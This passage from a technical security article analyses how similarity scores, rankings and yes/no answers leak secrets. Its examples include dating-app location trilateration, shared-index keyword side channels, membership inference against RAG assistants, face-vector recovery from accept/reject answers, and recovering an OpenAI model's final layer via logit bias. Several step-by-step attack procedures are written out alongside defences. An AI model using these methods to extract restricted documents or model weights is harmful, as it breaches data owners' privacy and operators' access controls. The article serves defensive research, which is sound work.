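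Against such an app, the attacker moves the false position away from the victim in small steps. When the reported distance jumps from 499 to 999 metres, the victim is 499 metres away. Repeating this in two other directions gives the other two circles. Dhondt and colleagues note that both of happn's rounded values allowed this attack, and that the finer one needed fewer steps. Bumble's rounded distances were open to the same attack in 2021.

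The apps that resisted trilateration rounded users' locations before computing distances. Tinder divides the map into one-mile squares and moves every user to the centre of their square. LOVOO does much the same with one-kilometre squares, and five other apps use only the user's town. An attacker can still measure distances exactly, but they lead only to the centre of a square or a town. The researchers could not test the remaining two apps, Tantan and Jaumo. Grindr also rounded users' coordinates before they reached its servers, but Dhondt and colleagues considered its squares, about 111 metres at the equator, too small.

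An application could do the same with embeddings by rounding the stored vector instead of the score. Rounding every coordinate of a random 768-dimensional vector to one decimal produces the same estimate as the earlier calculation, which has a cosine of 0.75 with the original. An attacker can recover this rounded vector completely, but more queries will not bring the estimate closer to the original. When the application rounded only the scores, 7,680 probes were enough to reach a cosine of 0.96. However, every legitimate search also has to use the coarser vector, and an estimate at 0.75 may still reveal what a document is about. The compression that many vector databases offer is not a substitute, because vendors design it to lose as little detail as possible.

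### Choosing the steps

To apply the BioAPI rule, the operator takes a set of typical queries, rounds the scores with larger and larger steps, and stops before the results or decisions become noticeably worse. The steps need not be equal. In *Hill-Climbing Attacks on Multibiometrics Recognition Systems*, Maiorana, Hine and Campisi (2015) evaluated unequal steps on systems that combine several biometrics. Gomez-Barrero and Galbally report in their survey that Maiorana and colleagues fixed the number of values in advance and placed the intervals with the Lloyd-Max quantizer, a standard method, to minimize the mean squared error between the rounded and original scores, and that this worked better than equal steps.

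Maiorana and colleagues present unequal rounding steps as a way to limit the attack without affecting recognition performance, but according to the survey, quantization schemes reduce accuracy. A system can avoid much of this loss of accuracy by making its own decisions on the exact score and rounding only the scores it releases. Any remaining loss then affects software that makes further decisions with the released scores.

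Rounding scores in finer steps near a threshold than elsewhere gives the most detail to an attacker who is adjusting an input to cross that threshold. It also helps an attacker who wants to reconstruct a document, since a search usually shows only scores above its threshold. Developers are often tempted to round this way because the difference between 0.79 and 0.81 matters when the threshold is 0.8. If people need help with borderline cases, the fine scores can go to a reviewer who is allowed to read the document.

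Labels such as high, medium and low are very large rounding steps. Singling out one case in a million takes at least three answers with two decimals, six with one decimal and thirteen with three labels. If "medium" begins at 0.5 and "high" at 0.8, the employee's six queries return low, low, medium, medium, medium and high. Changing "moves" to "closures" no longer changes the label, so the employee might have to get both "closures" and "Leeds" right before seeing any improvement. An attacker can still search for the two boundaries between labels.

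The server has to do the rounding. If it sends 0.8312 to the browser and the web page turns this into "high", anyone can read the number in the browser's developer tools. The finer distances in happn's network traffic were a milder form of the same mistake.

### Rounding before or after sorting

Many applications sort results by the exact score and round only for display. The order then reveals some of the detail that rounding removed. Suppose the blanked-out Leeds memo shows 0.8 and is ranked between two documents that the employee can open. The employee can use the embedding model to compute those documents' exact scores, 0.829 and 0.832. The memo's score must lie between these, so the employee knows it to within 0.003. An employee who can add documents to the index can also write some to bracket the memo's score.

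Grindr let users hide their distance but still sorted the people on the screen by distance. Two accounts working together could place themselves just before and just after a victim in the list. Dhondt and colleagues found a method that needed only one account, by repeatedly changing the minimum distance in requests to the server. It worked even in countries such as Egypt, where Grindr always hides distances because it considers its users there to be at high risk. Hornet, another dating app, also let users hide their distance, but Bukhteyev (2024), in *The Illusion of Privacy*, located users to within 10 metres. Hornet's developers have since made changes that reduced this accuracy.

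To prevent this, the application has to round the scores before sorting and break ties in a way that does not depend on the exact score, such as alphabetically or at random. It has to choose which results to show the same way. If it picks the top five by exact score and then rounds, the memo's presence in the list still depends on the exact score.

### The cost in ties and to other software

Sorting by rounded scores creates ties. If 200 passages have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, rounding to two decimals leaves about five passages on each value, and rounding to one decimal leaves about 50. An assistant that passes the best five to its language model would choose them almost arbitrarily from the top group and might miss the one that answers the question. An application can avoid most of this by using exact scores to rank the documents the user may open, and listing restricted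 documents separately, ordered by rounded score. The restricted list needs its own maximum length so that restricted documents never displace ones the user may open.

Other software may also depend on the scores. After one-decimal rounding, a program that discards results scoring below 0.78 will start accepting those from 0.75 upwards, because they arrive as 0.8. A program that merges results from several indexes by score will get many ties. Adler also objected that large steps make match scores harder for application software to interpret.

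A developer might solve this by letting the caller choose a cut-off that the server applies. If the server compares the cut-off with the exact score, the attacker can undo the rounding without changing the probe. For a result displayed as 0.8, the attacker sets the cut-off to 0.80 and sees whether the result disappears, then tries 0.775 or 0.825, halving the possible range with each query. Seven queries narrow the score to a range less than 0.001 wide.

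Four of the six vulnerable dating apps, Badoo, Bumble, Hinge and Hily, had a filter of this kind. Users could set a maximum distance, and the apps compared it with exact distances. Hinge and Hily did not display distances. TechRadar's *Privacy flaw in top dating apps could have revealed user location* reported that this attack was accurate to two metres. The KU Leuven researchers informed all the affected companies, which led to fixes. In a search service, the equivalent fix is to compare the caller's cut-off with the rounded score, so that cut-offs of 0.76 and 0.79 return the same results.

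## Removing scores but still returning results or answers

An application can also hide the scores and return only a ranked list of results, an unordered set, or an answer that a language model writes from the results. Five scores between 0 and 1, each with two decimals, can form more than ten billion combinations (101⁵), whereas five results can appear in only 120 orders, and returning them as an unordered set removes that information too. But the choice of results and any ranking still depend on the scores.

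### The position of a hidden document

A ranked list can be enough to recover a restricted document's vector if the document keeps its place in the list. Suppose the staff assistant shows the Leeds memo as a blank line with no score. For one query the blank line appears above the VPN guide, and for another it appears below. Somewhere between these two queries, the memo and the guide have the same score. An attacker who can submit vectors can find that point by bisection, as with the boundaries of a rounded score. The employee can open the guide and compute its score at that point, say 0.6127. The memo has the same score, which gives one linear equation for the memo's vector.

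A 768-dimensional vector requires 768 equations. At 20 halvings per equation, these take 15,360 queries, compared with 768 when the assistant shows exact scores. The employee should compare the memo with several documents, because the guide's own vector satisfies every equation that comes from the guide. An employee who can only type sentences cannot get as close to the crossing points. Leaving out the blank line prevents this comparison.

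### How a shared index reveals other customers' words

A ranked list can also reveal something about documents that never appear in it. This happens in keyword search, which many RAG systems combine with vector search. Keyword search usually ranks documents with a formula called TF-IDF or a relative of it such as BM25. In its basic form, the score of a document d for a search term t is

score(t, d) = tf(t, d) × [1 + log(N / (df(t) + 1))]

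Here tf(t, d) is the number of times term t occurs in document d, N is the number of documents in the index, and df(t) is the number of documents that contain t. A term that appears in many documents gets a lower score because it does less to distinguish them.

Many services keep all their customers' documents in one index because separate indexes cost more. When a customer searches, the service ranks the matching documents and removes those the customer isn't allowed to open. The removed documents still count towards N and df(t), so they affect the scores of the remaining documents.

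For example, a customer might want to know whether anyone else on the service has a document about a takeover code-named Bluewren. The customer uploads one document containing only "Bluewren" and another containing only a random 16-letter string, then searches for each term. In an index of a million documents, the random string scores 1 + ln(1,000,000/2) = 14.12. "Bluewren" scores the same if nobody else has used it. If one other document contains the code name, its score falls to 1 + ln(1,000,000/3) = 13.72, and if ten others do, it falls to 12.33.

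In 2005, Büttcher and Clarke pointed out this leak in file search on shared computers. In *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes* (2017), Wang, Grubbs and colleagues used it in a working attack on commercial services. They only checked whether the target term scored lower than a random string in the same document, so they did not need to know a service's exact formula.

On GitHub, scores for the same search term varied at around the fourth decimal place between searches as other people added files. A second document containing the term had a much larger effect, lowering the score from 9.04 to 8.84.

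A bigger obstacle was that GitHub had split its index into many parts, called shards, and computed document frequencies separately in each. The attacker's document has to be in the same shard as the victim's, but GitHub does not reveal where it puts a document. Wang and colleagues therefore placed a document of their own in every shard they could find:

1. Create a document in a new repository, which GitHub assigns to a shard.
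2. Write the same random string into this document and all the documents kept so far.
3. Search for the string. If the new document scores lower than it does for a string that appears nowhere else, it shares a shard with one of the others and can be discarded. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Repeat until new documents stop landing in new shards.

This took 104 hours and 1,026 repositories from a single account, and produced 191 documents, each in a different shard. The researchers stopped after 100 repositories in a row had landed in known shards. They may have missed a few shards, but every later test victim was in one of the 191.

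They then put 50 random strings in a test document and searched for these and 50 control strings. In 50 repetitions, the attack found every string in the document and none of the controls. Real secrets would cause more errors, because short terms often occur by chance in other people's files. Almost every search for a random string of four or five characters gave a false positive, but at nine or more characters the false-positive rate was below 0.5 percent.

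GitHub allowed 5,000 searches an hour, so one account could test about 120,000 terms a day in one shard. An attacker who knows the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit card number has a million possibilities left. Wang and colleagues estimate that testing them in one shard takes less than a day, but at 120,000 a day it would take more than eight days. Their estimate is realistic if the attacker also uses the card's check digit to rule out nine in ten candidates, which leaves 100,000. A match shows that the number is somewhere in the shard, but not whose document contains it.

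### The same attack without scores

GitHub's website ranked search results but didn't show their scores. To attack such a list, the customer puts "Bluewren" in one document and a random string in another document in the same shard, then searches for both terms together. If nobody else has used the code name, the two documents have equal scores, and the service breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as sorting by document name. The customer chooses the names so that the "Bluewren" document comes first. If another customer's document contains the code name, the "Bluewren" document scores lower and comes second.

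When Wang and colleagues tried this on GitHub, the order of the results stayed the same while the victim's document was empty, then reversed after they added the term to it. This was a brief check, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it would fail.

The attack failed on Orchestrate.io, a database service. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an unusual formula that weighted query terms differently depending on their order. Two documents that would have tied under TF-IDF therefore scored differently from the start. An attacker could probably compensate by repeating a term in one document until the scores nearly matched, so other services should not count on this as a defence.

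Xen.do, which searched a customer's email and cloud storage accounts together, immediately removed scores from its API after the researchers' report. Without scores, the attack reveals less. With them, Wang and colleagues could estimate how many GitHub documents contained a term, with an average error of less than three documents in tests with up to 999. A ranked list shows only which of two terms is rarer, so to estimate a number, the attacker would have to plant random strings in two, five or ten documents and compare the target term with each. But the GitHub result suggests that an attacker doesn't need scores to learn whether a term exists.

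Pure vector search does not have this leak, because the cosine similarity between a query and a document does not depend on any other document. Adding keyword search to vector search can introduce the leak. One remedy is to compute document frequencies from public documents only.

### Unordered sets and the embedding model

Elastic, the company whose software GitHub used for search, suggested that services could turn off scoring and ranking where they don't need them. This stops the attack on shared indexes. Shuffling the results does not always stop it, because a service that returns only the top few results still uses scores to choose them. With a limit of one result, the search for "Bluewren" and the random string returns only the highest-scoring document.

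Unordered result sets can also reveal which embedding model a system uses, as in the Embedding Inference Attack by Raelijohn and colleagues. The attack assumes the attacker has a copy of the documents, for example because they are public, and a list of candidate models that includes the right one. The attacker embeds the documents with every candidate and works out which documents each would return for a query. The attacker then sends the query to the real system, eliminates every candidate whose set differs from the real one, and repeats this with new queries until only one candidate is left.

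Raelijohn and colleagues compare the sets with the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. If two sets of three documents have two in common, their index is 2/4, or 0.5. A candidate stays on the list only if its index is 1.

One test used 13 open models and about 7,400 web passages, with each model in turn treated as the hidden one. A language model wrote 7,433 questions about the passages. With three results per search, 1,249 of these questions could each rule out every wrong model. With five results the number rose to 4,547, because the models have more chances to differ in a larger set. Queries unrelated to the documents also worked, including all eleven strings of random letters, all eleven instructions such as "Short answer only" and all eleven questions about the system itself.

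In a further test with AnythingLLM, an open-source RAG application, the language model generally refused to answer the random strings. The application still retrieved passages for them, and the attacker needed only those passages.

Raelijohn and colleagues conclude that the attack remains effective when a second model, a reranker, makes the final selection. In the tests, the reranker chose three passages from the embedding model's top 25. The number of questions that distinguished the models rose from 1,249 to 1,860, and seven of the eleven instructions and nine of the eleven random strings still worked. However, they counted how often the wrong models returned different sets from the hidden system, and a reranker also changes the set that the right model returns. An attacker who leaves the reranker out of the simulation may therefore eliminate the right model too.

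Requiring a minimum similarity had a clearer effect. At a threshold of 0.5, none of the random strings, instructions or questions about the system could identify the model any longer. The table shows how many of the 7,433 ordinary questions still identified it when a search returned up to three results. For four of the models, it also shows recall, the share of relevant passages that the search found. Raelijohn and colleagues measured recall separately, with up to 1,000 results per search.

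| Threshold | Questions that identify the model | Recall, e5-large-v2 | Recall, gtr-t5-base | Recall, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Recall, LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,249 | 97.8% | 97.9% | 96.5% | 54.2% |
| 0.25 | 1,247 | 97.8% | 97.9% | 96.5% | 54.2% |
| 0.50 | 580 | 97.8% | 97.9% | 93.2% | 14.6% |
| 0.60 | 194 | 97.8% | 97.9% | 81.8% | 1.7% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 97.8% | 76.9% | 39.4% | 0.1% |

The threshold has no apparent downside with e5-large-v2 because it removes almost nothing. Even at 0.75, an average of 998.6 of the 1,000 passages still passed. This model gives high scores to almost every passage, so the same threshold probably protects it less than it protects the other models.

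Recall over 1,000 results also overstates the loss for an assistant that uses only the best few. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, so it measures quality at the top of the list. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, it fell from 0.305 to 0.300 at a threshold of 0.60, but to 0.209 at 0.75. An operator using this model could therefore set a threshold of 0.60 with little harm to the best results. This would make the attack harder but not prevent it, because an attacker who can guess the threshold can look for one of the remaining questions offline before contacting the system.

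The attack is also harder against a private collection, because the attacker cannot embed documents they do not have. The employee could still try it using the documents they are allowed to open, by comparing which of them the staff assistant returns.

### Answers without passages

An application can hide the retrieved passages too and show only the written answer. Raelijohn and colleagues suggest this as a defence against their attack, but note that users can then no longer check where the information came from.

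If the assistant writes its answer from the Leeds memo, the employee may be able to find out which office is closing just by asking. Membership inference matters when a text's presence in the collection is itself sensitive. For example, someone with a copy of a patient's record might want to know whether it is in a clinic's collection of cases of a particular disease.

The attacker could quote the record and ask the assistant whether it is right. A "yes" proves little, because the assistant may have retrieved similar records that support the same statements. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *DCMI*, deal with this by asking twice:

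1. The attacker quotes the text and asks whether it is right, yes or no.
2. A language model replaces about 6 percent of the words, typically adjectives and adverbs, with their opposites.
3. The attacker asks the same question about the altered text.
4. If the answer changes from yes to no, the attacker concludes that the text is in the collection.

The assistant is likely to detect that "severe" has become "mild" if it has the original record, but it will tend to give the same answer both times if it has only similar records.

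Gao and colleagues tested the attack on five RAG designs, using one collection of conversations between patients and doctors and one of scientific papers on COVID-19. Half of the test texts were in the collection, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The attack was right 69.0 percent of the time on average for the conversations and 68.5 percent for the papers. In another version, the attacker could also see the probability of the answer "yes" and had sample texts for tuning the attack, which raised the averages to 74.2 and 73.2 percent. Hiding the probabilities therefore lowered the attack's accuracy by about five percentage points at most.

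The researchers also loaded the medical conversations into two widely used RAG platforms. Using only the written answers, the attack was right 61.9 percent of the time on Dify and 74.2 percent on MaxKB.

Gao and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, meaning how often the attack identifies an absent text as present. This rate matters a great deal when most of the texts an attacker tests are absent. If an attacker tests 10,000 patient records, 100 of which are in the collection, and the attack is right 75 percent of the time for both present and absent records, it correctly identifies 75 records as present but wrongly identifies 2,475 others. Only about 3 percent of its positive results are then correct.

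### Setting the assistant an exam

*E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the false positives by asking many questions about a document's details. A language model reads the attacker's copy and writes a 28-question exam on its numbers, names, definitions, section titles and conditions. For the Leeds memo, one question might be which month the lease ends, with five possible answers. The other formats are true-or-false questions, questions with more than one correct option, and fill-in-the-blank sentences.

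A program marks the answers against the document and computes a score from 0 to 100. Gap-filling questions count for 31.2 points, questions with several correct options for 30.0, those with one correct option for 21.4, and true-or-false questions for 17.4. A total of 62.2 or more means the document is probably in the collection. Without the document, the assistant has to guess or rely on general knowledge, so it is unlikely to get enough specific details right.

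Guan and colleagues tested this on three collections of medical and scientific texts with four language models. Half of the tested documents were again present, and accuracy ranged from 97.7 to 99.9 percent. With the threshold set to allow a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, the attack still found 81.7 to 99.8 percent of the documents that were present. The best earlier method in each test found 31 to 51 percent. If the attacker with 10,000 patient records finds 98 of the 100 that are present at this rate, there are only about 50 false positives, and two thirds of the positive results are correct.

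The exam needs far more queries than DCMI, which uses two per document. The exam's results levelled off at 20 to 24 questions per document. Testing 10,000 records with 28 questions each takes 280,000 queries, compared with 20,000 for DCMI.

The tests may also make the attack look more precise than it would be in a company. Guan and colleagues removed duplicates from their collections, and most of the details in a scientific abstract probably appear in no other abstract. In a company, meeting minutes or a list of questions for staff may contain the same facts as the Leeds memo, so the assistant could pass the exam without having the memo. A high score would still show that the facts are in the collection, which may be all the attacker wants to know.

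### Defences against membership inference

Gao and colleagues tried three defences against DCMI in its answers-only version.

| Defence | Accuracy of DCMI |
|---|---|
| None | 77.9% |
| Instructions in the assistant's prompt | 70.2% |
| Rewriting the user's question | 54.7% |
| Turning the passages into short statements of fact | 51.9% |

The added instructions told the assistant not to confirm whether a particular text exists, not to repeat its sources, and to rephrase them before answering. These instructions had a limited effect, perhaps because an attacker using DCMI asks whether a statement is right rather than whether a text exists.

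Paraphrasing the user's question before the search reduced the attack's performance to close to random guessing. DCMI relies on the effect of changing a few words, which a paraphrase can easily obscure. Gao and colleagues expect paraphrasing to make the assistant's answers slightly worse but do not give a figure.

The most effective defence used GPT-3.5 to reduce each retrieved passage to simple relations, such as "Leeds office, closes in, March". The assistant then wrote its answer from these relations, without access to the original wording. This adds an extra language model call for every question and may lose details that users need.

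Rewriting is not as successful against E-MIA. When Guan and colleagues rewrote the questions, their attack's accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, to 98.8 percent. Rewriting the answers, or both, made no real difference either. A rewritten question has to keep the facts that the user is asking about, and the exam tests those facts. Reducing passages to short statements might remove some of the details in the exam, but the assistant needs many of the same details to answer ordinary questions.

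Refusing suspicious questions is not a reliable alternative. At least 99.7 percent of the exam questions passed each of three programs designed to detect malicious inputs, because they look like normal questions about a document. Searching only the documents that the user may open works, unless one of them contains the same facts.

### Where removing scores helps

Removing scores helps most against someone who wants to reconstruct a hidden text from its vector. The attacker can no longer use each score as an equation for the vector or see whether a new wording came slightly closer to the hidden text. If the results also don't show where restricted documents rank, the attacker can't compare them with other documents. As with rounding, removing scores mainly disrupts outside software that uses them.

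Removing scores protects much less against membership inference. The DCMI attack lost only a few percentage points without probabilities, and E-MIA does not use scores. A customer can also use the order of results to learn whether a word appears in another tenant's documents.

Hiding scores also does little to stop an attacker who wants to plant a document for the assistant to retrieve. Because the attacker wrote the document, they can compute its similarity to any question on their own computer once they have identified the embedding model. They can then improve the wording offline and use the real system only to check whether the document appears.

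## Returning only a yes or a no

The coarsest possible answer is a single bit. A face login accepts or rejects, a filter blocks a message or lets it through, and a search shows a restricted item or doesn't. A fast reply caused by a cache hit also amounts to a "yes". An attacker who can choose queries freely can still recover a hidden vector almost exactly from such answers. The published attack on faces needed about twenty times as many queries as it would have with exact scores.

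### Why one bit seems safe

Some face recognition systems use fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read. According to Rahimi and colleagues, the first of these systems returned similarity scores. Newer ones also compare the score with the threshold under encryption and return only "accept" or "reject". This defeats ordinary hill climbing, because almost every starting point, and every small change to it, gets the same "reject".

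Random guessing reveals very little either. Suppose a system wrongly accepts one stranger in a thousand. An attacker who submits a stranger's face already knows that the answer will almost certainly be "no", so the average answer carries only about a hundredth of a bit of information:

0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.011

A yes-or-no answer gives a full bit of information only when both answers are equally likely. An efficient attacker therefore sends queries near the edge of the accepted region, where the answer is hardest to predict.

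### Finding the edge of the cone

The inputs that pass a cosine threshold T form a cone around the hidden vector f. At the edge of the cone, the similarity is exactly T, so any vector q of length 1 on the edge satisfies

q · f = T

This is a linear equation for f, like the one an exact score gives. The attacker knows what the score must be at the edge between a yes and a no, even without seeing it.

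In two dimensions, the cone is a wedge. Suppose the hidden vector points at 50 degrees and the threshold is 0.8, which allows 36.87 degrees on either side. The system then accepts every direction from 13.13 to 86.87 degrees. The attacker starts out knowing only that 30 degrees passes and 110 degrees fails. They try the direction halfway between, 70 degrees, which passes, then 90 degrees, which fails, and keep halving the gap with 80, 85, 87.5, 86.25 and 86.875 degrees. After these seven queries, the upper edge must lie between 86.25 and 86.875 degrees. Seven more queries on the other side put the lower edge between 13.125 and 13.75 degrees. The hidden vector is halfway between the edges, so the attacker knows its direction to within about a third of a degree.

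Rahimi and colleagues use the same idea in 512 dimensions:

1. Submit the vectors of other people's faces until one of them, c, passes.
2. Choose a random direction perpendicular to c and rotate c towards it by slightly more than 2 arccos(T). The result, o, lies outside the cone.
3. Submit the vector halfway between c and o, rescaled to length 1. If it passes, continue with the half nearer o, otherwise with the half nearer c. Do this P times.
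4. Write down the equation q · f = T for the point q where the search ended.
5. Go back to c and repeat steps 2 to 4 in new directions until there are d equations, then solve them.

The rotation in step 2 always leads out of the cone, whatever its direction, because c is at most arccos(T) from f and the rotation is more than twice that angle.

Keeping the threshold secret doesn't prevent the attack. If the attacker writes 1 instead of T on the right-hand side of every equation, the solution is f/T, which points in the same direction as f. Rescaling it to length 1 gives f. Step 2 needs only a large enough angle, which the attacker can check with one query.

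When a system compares vectors by squared distance, the inputs it accepts form a sphere instead of a cone. The attacker finds d + 1 points on the sphere's surface and computes the centre.

### What the attack costs

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of other people's faces that the system wrongly accepts. On average, it takes 1/FMR attempts to find the first accepted vector. Each of the d equations then takes P queries, so the expected total is

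1/FMR + P × d

For d = 512, P = 20 and an FMR of 0.1 percent, the attack needs 1,000 + 10,240 = 11,240 queries, which take a little over three hours at one query a second. With exact scores, it would need 512 queries, which take less than nine minutes.

| Dimensions | Halvings per equation | False match rate | Expected queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 20 | 1% | 10,340 |
| 512 | 20 | 0.1% | 11,240 |
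| 512 | 10 | 0.1% | 6,120 |
| 512 | 20 | 0.0001% | 1,010,240 |
| 1,536 | 20 | 0.1% | 31,720 |

A stricter threshold adds queries only to the first step, finding one accepted vector. At an FMR of one in a million, that step takes 99 percent of the queries. An attacker who already has an accepted vector, for example from a photo of the target, skips this step and needs only the other 10,240 queries.

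If the attacker knows nothing about the vector, this is close to the minimum, because determining 512 numbers to 20 binary digits each takes at least 10,240 yes-or-no answers. An attacker can manage with far fewer only by accepting less precision or by knowing in advance which vectors are plausible.

### Results on faces

In 2025, Rahimi and colleagues tested the attack on squared-distance matching, with 300 targets from one photo collection and two face models. The attack took an average of 10,360 attempts at an FMR of 1 percent and 11,260 at 0.1 percent. The average error was at most 0.00007, compared with system thresholds between 0.967 and 1.444. The attacker's calculations took less than two seconds, not counting the time an encrypted matcher would need to answer.

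They then generated a face image from each recovered vector and tested whether face recognition systems would accept it as the target.

| Comparison | Generated images accepted |
|---|---|
| Same photo of the target, same face model | 99–100% |
| Another photo of the target, same face model | 77.3–99.3% |
| Same photo of the target, different face model | 48.6–85.3% |
| Another photo of the target, different face model | 33.6–80% |

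The acceptance rates differed by less than three percentage points when the vectors were recovered from exact scores. Restricting the answers to one bit therefore slowed the attack but did not noticeably worsen its results. The last two rows also show that a leak from one system can put a person's accounts on other systems at risk.

The 2026 paper extends the attack to cosine similarity and adds a second photo collection. Rahimi and colleagues used 20 halvings per equation and recovered between 97.6 and 100 percent of the targets with an error below 1 percent of the system's threshold. The recovery rate varied with the face model, photo collection, threshold and similarity measure.

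They compared this with a simpler attack that collects all the wrongly accepted faces and averages their vectors. With the same number of queries, it reached that accuracy for at most 4 percent of the targets, and in most settings for none. More queries hardly help, because the accepted faces cluster on the side of the target where faces are more common, which pulls the average in that direction.

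Rahimi and colleagues reduced the number of queries to about 2,000 by using knowledge of what faces look like. They searched for the edge in the same way but stopped after far fewer equations, then used a diffusion model to find a face whose vector satisfied those equations. Finding the first accepted face takes 100 to 1,000 queries and each equation takes 20, so 2,000 queries yield between 50 and 95 equations. This is consistent with the roughly 90 exact scores that the same method needed. The attacker can't use the more efficient principal components here, because the search starts in random directions and the attacker doesn't control where it meets the edge.

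### When the attacker can only type

The user of the staff assistant has to type sentences, and there may be no sentence whose vector lies halfway between two given ones.

Suppose the assistant shows only the notice "a restricted document matches your question" when the Leeds memo scores above 0.8. "Office closures in Leeds", at 0.83, triggers the notice, but "office closures", at 0.71, does not, so the edge of the cone lies between the vectors of these two sentences. If an employee treats the average of the two vectors as a point on the edge, the resulting equation has an error of up to 0.06, comparable to the error from rounding scores in steps of 0.12. Adding filler words can bring the two sentences closer to the edge, but not as close as halving the gap between them 20 times would.

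The employee may not need the equations. Each answer before the first "yes" reveals almost nothing, but afterwards the employee can change one word at a time and see whether the notice disappears. If it stays when they remove "office" but disappears when they remove "Leeds", the memo is probably about Leeds. Someone who already suspects the subject can get a first "yes" within a few queries, because a search threshold has to accept ordinary questions about a document. The same method shows which words make a filter block a message.

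### Recovering a language model's scores from its chosen words

A language model also computes similarity-like scores. Before choosing the next token, it assigns a raw score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. Each logit is essentially the dot product of a vector representing the text so far and a vector belonging to the token. The token vectors make up the model's final layer, which companies usually keep secret for their commercial models.

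Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, with the company's permission. They collected the logits for many prompts. Each list of logits can have around 100,000 entries, but all the lists are combinations of a much smaller number of underlying lists. That number is the model's width, the length of its internal vectors. The same data determine the final layer up to a linear transformation.

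The API returned only the five highest logprobs, but it also accepted a logit bias, a number that the caller can add to the logit of any chosen token. The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five beside the token R that would normally come first. For each of these tokens i, the original difference in logits is

logitᵢ − logit_R = logprobᵢ − logprob_R − B

For example, if a token's logprob is 12 higher than R's after a bias of 20, its logit was originally 8 lower than R's. Each query reveals four logits in this way.

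| Model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. For the GPT-3.5 models, the researchers found the width but did not extract the layer. They saw no immediate practical harm in learning a single layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of a model.

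OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. OpenAI's logit bias still affects which token the model chooses, but it no longer changes the logprobs the API returns. Developers noticed this in early March 2024. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one developer who had been using the bias to read the logprobs of particular tokens asked for another way to do it.

Carlini and colleagues then showed that the chosen token is enough. At temperature 0, a setting that removes randomness, the model always chooses the token with the highest logit. The attacker adds a bias to another token and checks whether the model now chooses it over the usual top token. If it does, the attacker tries a smaller bias; if not, a larger one. The smallest bias that works equals the gap between the two logits. This is the same method as the search for the edge of the cone, with each query returning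 a yes or a no.

An attacker can save queries by adding biases to many tokens at once. When one token wins, its logit plus its bias is at least as high as every other token's, so a single answer gives hundreds of inequalities. In the most efficient version, the attacker chooses biases that give each token a similar chance of winning.

| What the attacker sees | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
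|---|---|---|---|
| Five highest logprobs | Four tokens at a time | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Highest logprob only | Bias of 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Chosen token | One token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Chosen token | Many tokens at once | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| Chosen token | Many tokens with similar chances | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Each additional bit of precision halves the error. Without logprobs, the best method needs about fifteen times as many queries as the original attack and is less precise. Carlini and colleagues did not run it against OpenAI's commercial models, because doing so would have made the experiment much more expensive.

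A better method could not reduce the number of queries by much. If the API allows biases on 300 tokens at a time, each answer reveals at most log₂(300), or about 8.2 bits. Carlini and colleagues use this limit to derive a minimum of about three queries per logit at 18 bits of precision, assuming the logits are spread evenly over the possible range.

They suggest replacing logit bias with a list of tokens the model may not use. This would stop the attack but keep some legitimate uses. A caller could still rank the tokens by blocking the most likely one each time, but at temperature 0 would not see how far apart their logits are.

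For the staff assistant, the secret is the retrieved text. If the assistant passes its users' API settings on to the model, an employee can start a sentence about the office due to close and measure how much bias they must add to "York" before the model outputs it instead of "Leeds". An unusually large amount suggests that the model was given a text about Leeds. The operator can prevent this by setting the parameters on the server and ignoring any that users send.

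### What the APIs return in 2026

OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* still lists both parameters. Callers can set a logit bias between −100 and 100 and request up to 20 logprobs for each position in the answer. According to the page, support depends on the model, particularly for newer reasoning models.

Developers' reports show some of these differences. According to an error message in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not support logprobs. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer received logprobs from GPT-5.1 after turning its reasoning off, but not when the answer had to follow a fixed data format. A code example in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* uses logit bias with gpt-5-chat-latest and marks logprobs as unavailable. The chosen-token attack needs that combination, although the thread doesn't test the attack.

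Google has also exposed logprobs. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows that 20 logprobs from a single call to Gemini 2.0 are enough to determine the number format in which the model computes its logits. The method also worked on OpenAI models up to GPT-4.1. Removing the influence of logit bias therefore stops one attack that uses logprobs, but not all of them.

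An operator should test the exact model and settings its application uses, since a parameter may work for one model and fail for another. If the application doesn't need logprobs, its server should not pass them on.

### When one bit is enough

One-bit answers can protect a hidden vector if the attacker gets few queries. With 100 attempts and a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1 percent, the chance of finding an accepted face is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. An attacker who starts with an accepted vector can find five points on the edge in 100 attempts, out of the 512 that the equations require. The protection holds only if the limit covers all attempts against the same target, from any account.

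Yes-or-no answers also help if the attacker cannot choose the vectors, as when a login system accepts only vectors from its own tamper-resistant camera. Accepting only text gives partial protection, because a user may learn a document's subject without finding its exact vector.

The number of answers an attacker needs also depends on the size of the secret. Recovering a vector of 512 precise numbers takes thousands of answers, but a single answer may be enough for membership inference, where the attacker wants to learn only a yes or a no.

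An application can allow unlimited queries only if its answers don't depend on the secret. For example, the staff assistant could search only the documents that the employee may open.

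## Limiting and monitoring queries

When answers depend on a secret, the operator can limit how many an attacker collects and watch for signs of probing. Rahimi and colleagues (2025) use the number of attempts to measure how practical an attack is, because many systems cap attempts or look for unusual ones. A cap helps only if it is lower than the number of answers the attack needs, and monitoring can't detect an attack that looks like ordinary use.

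### Setting a limit from the cost of an attack

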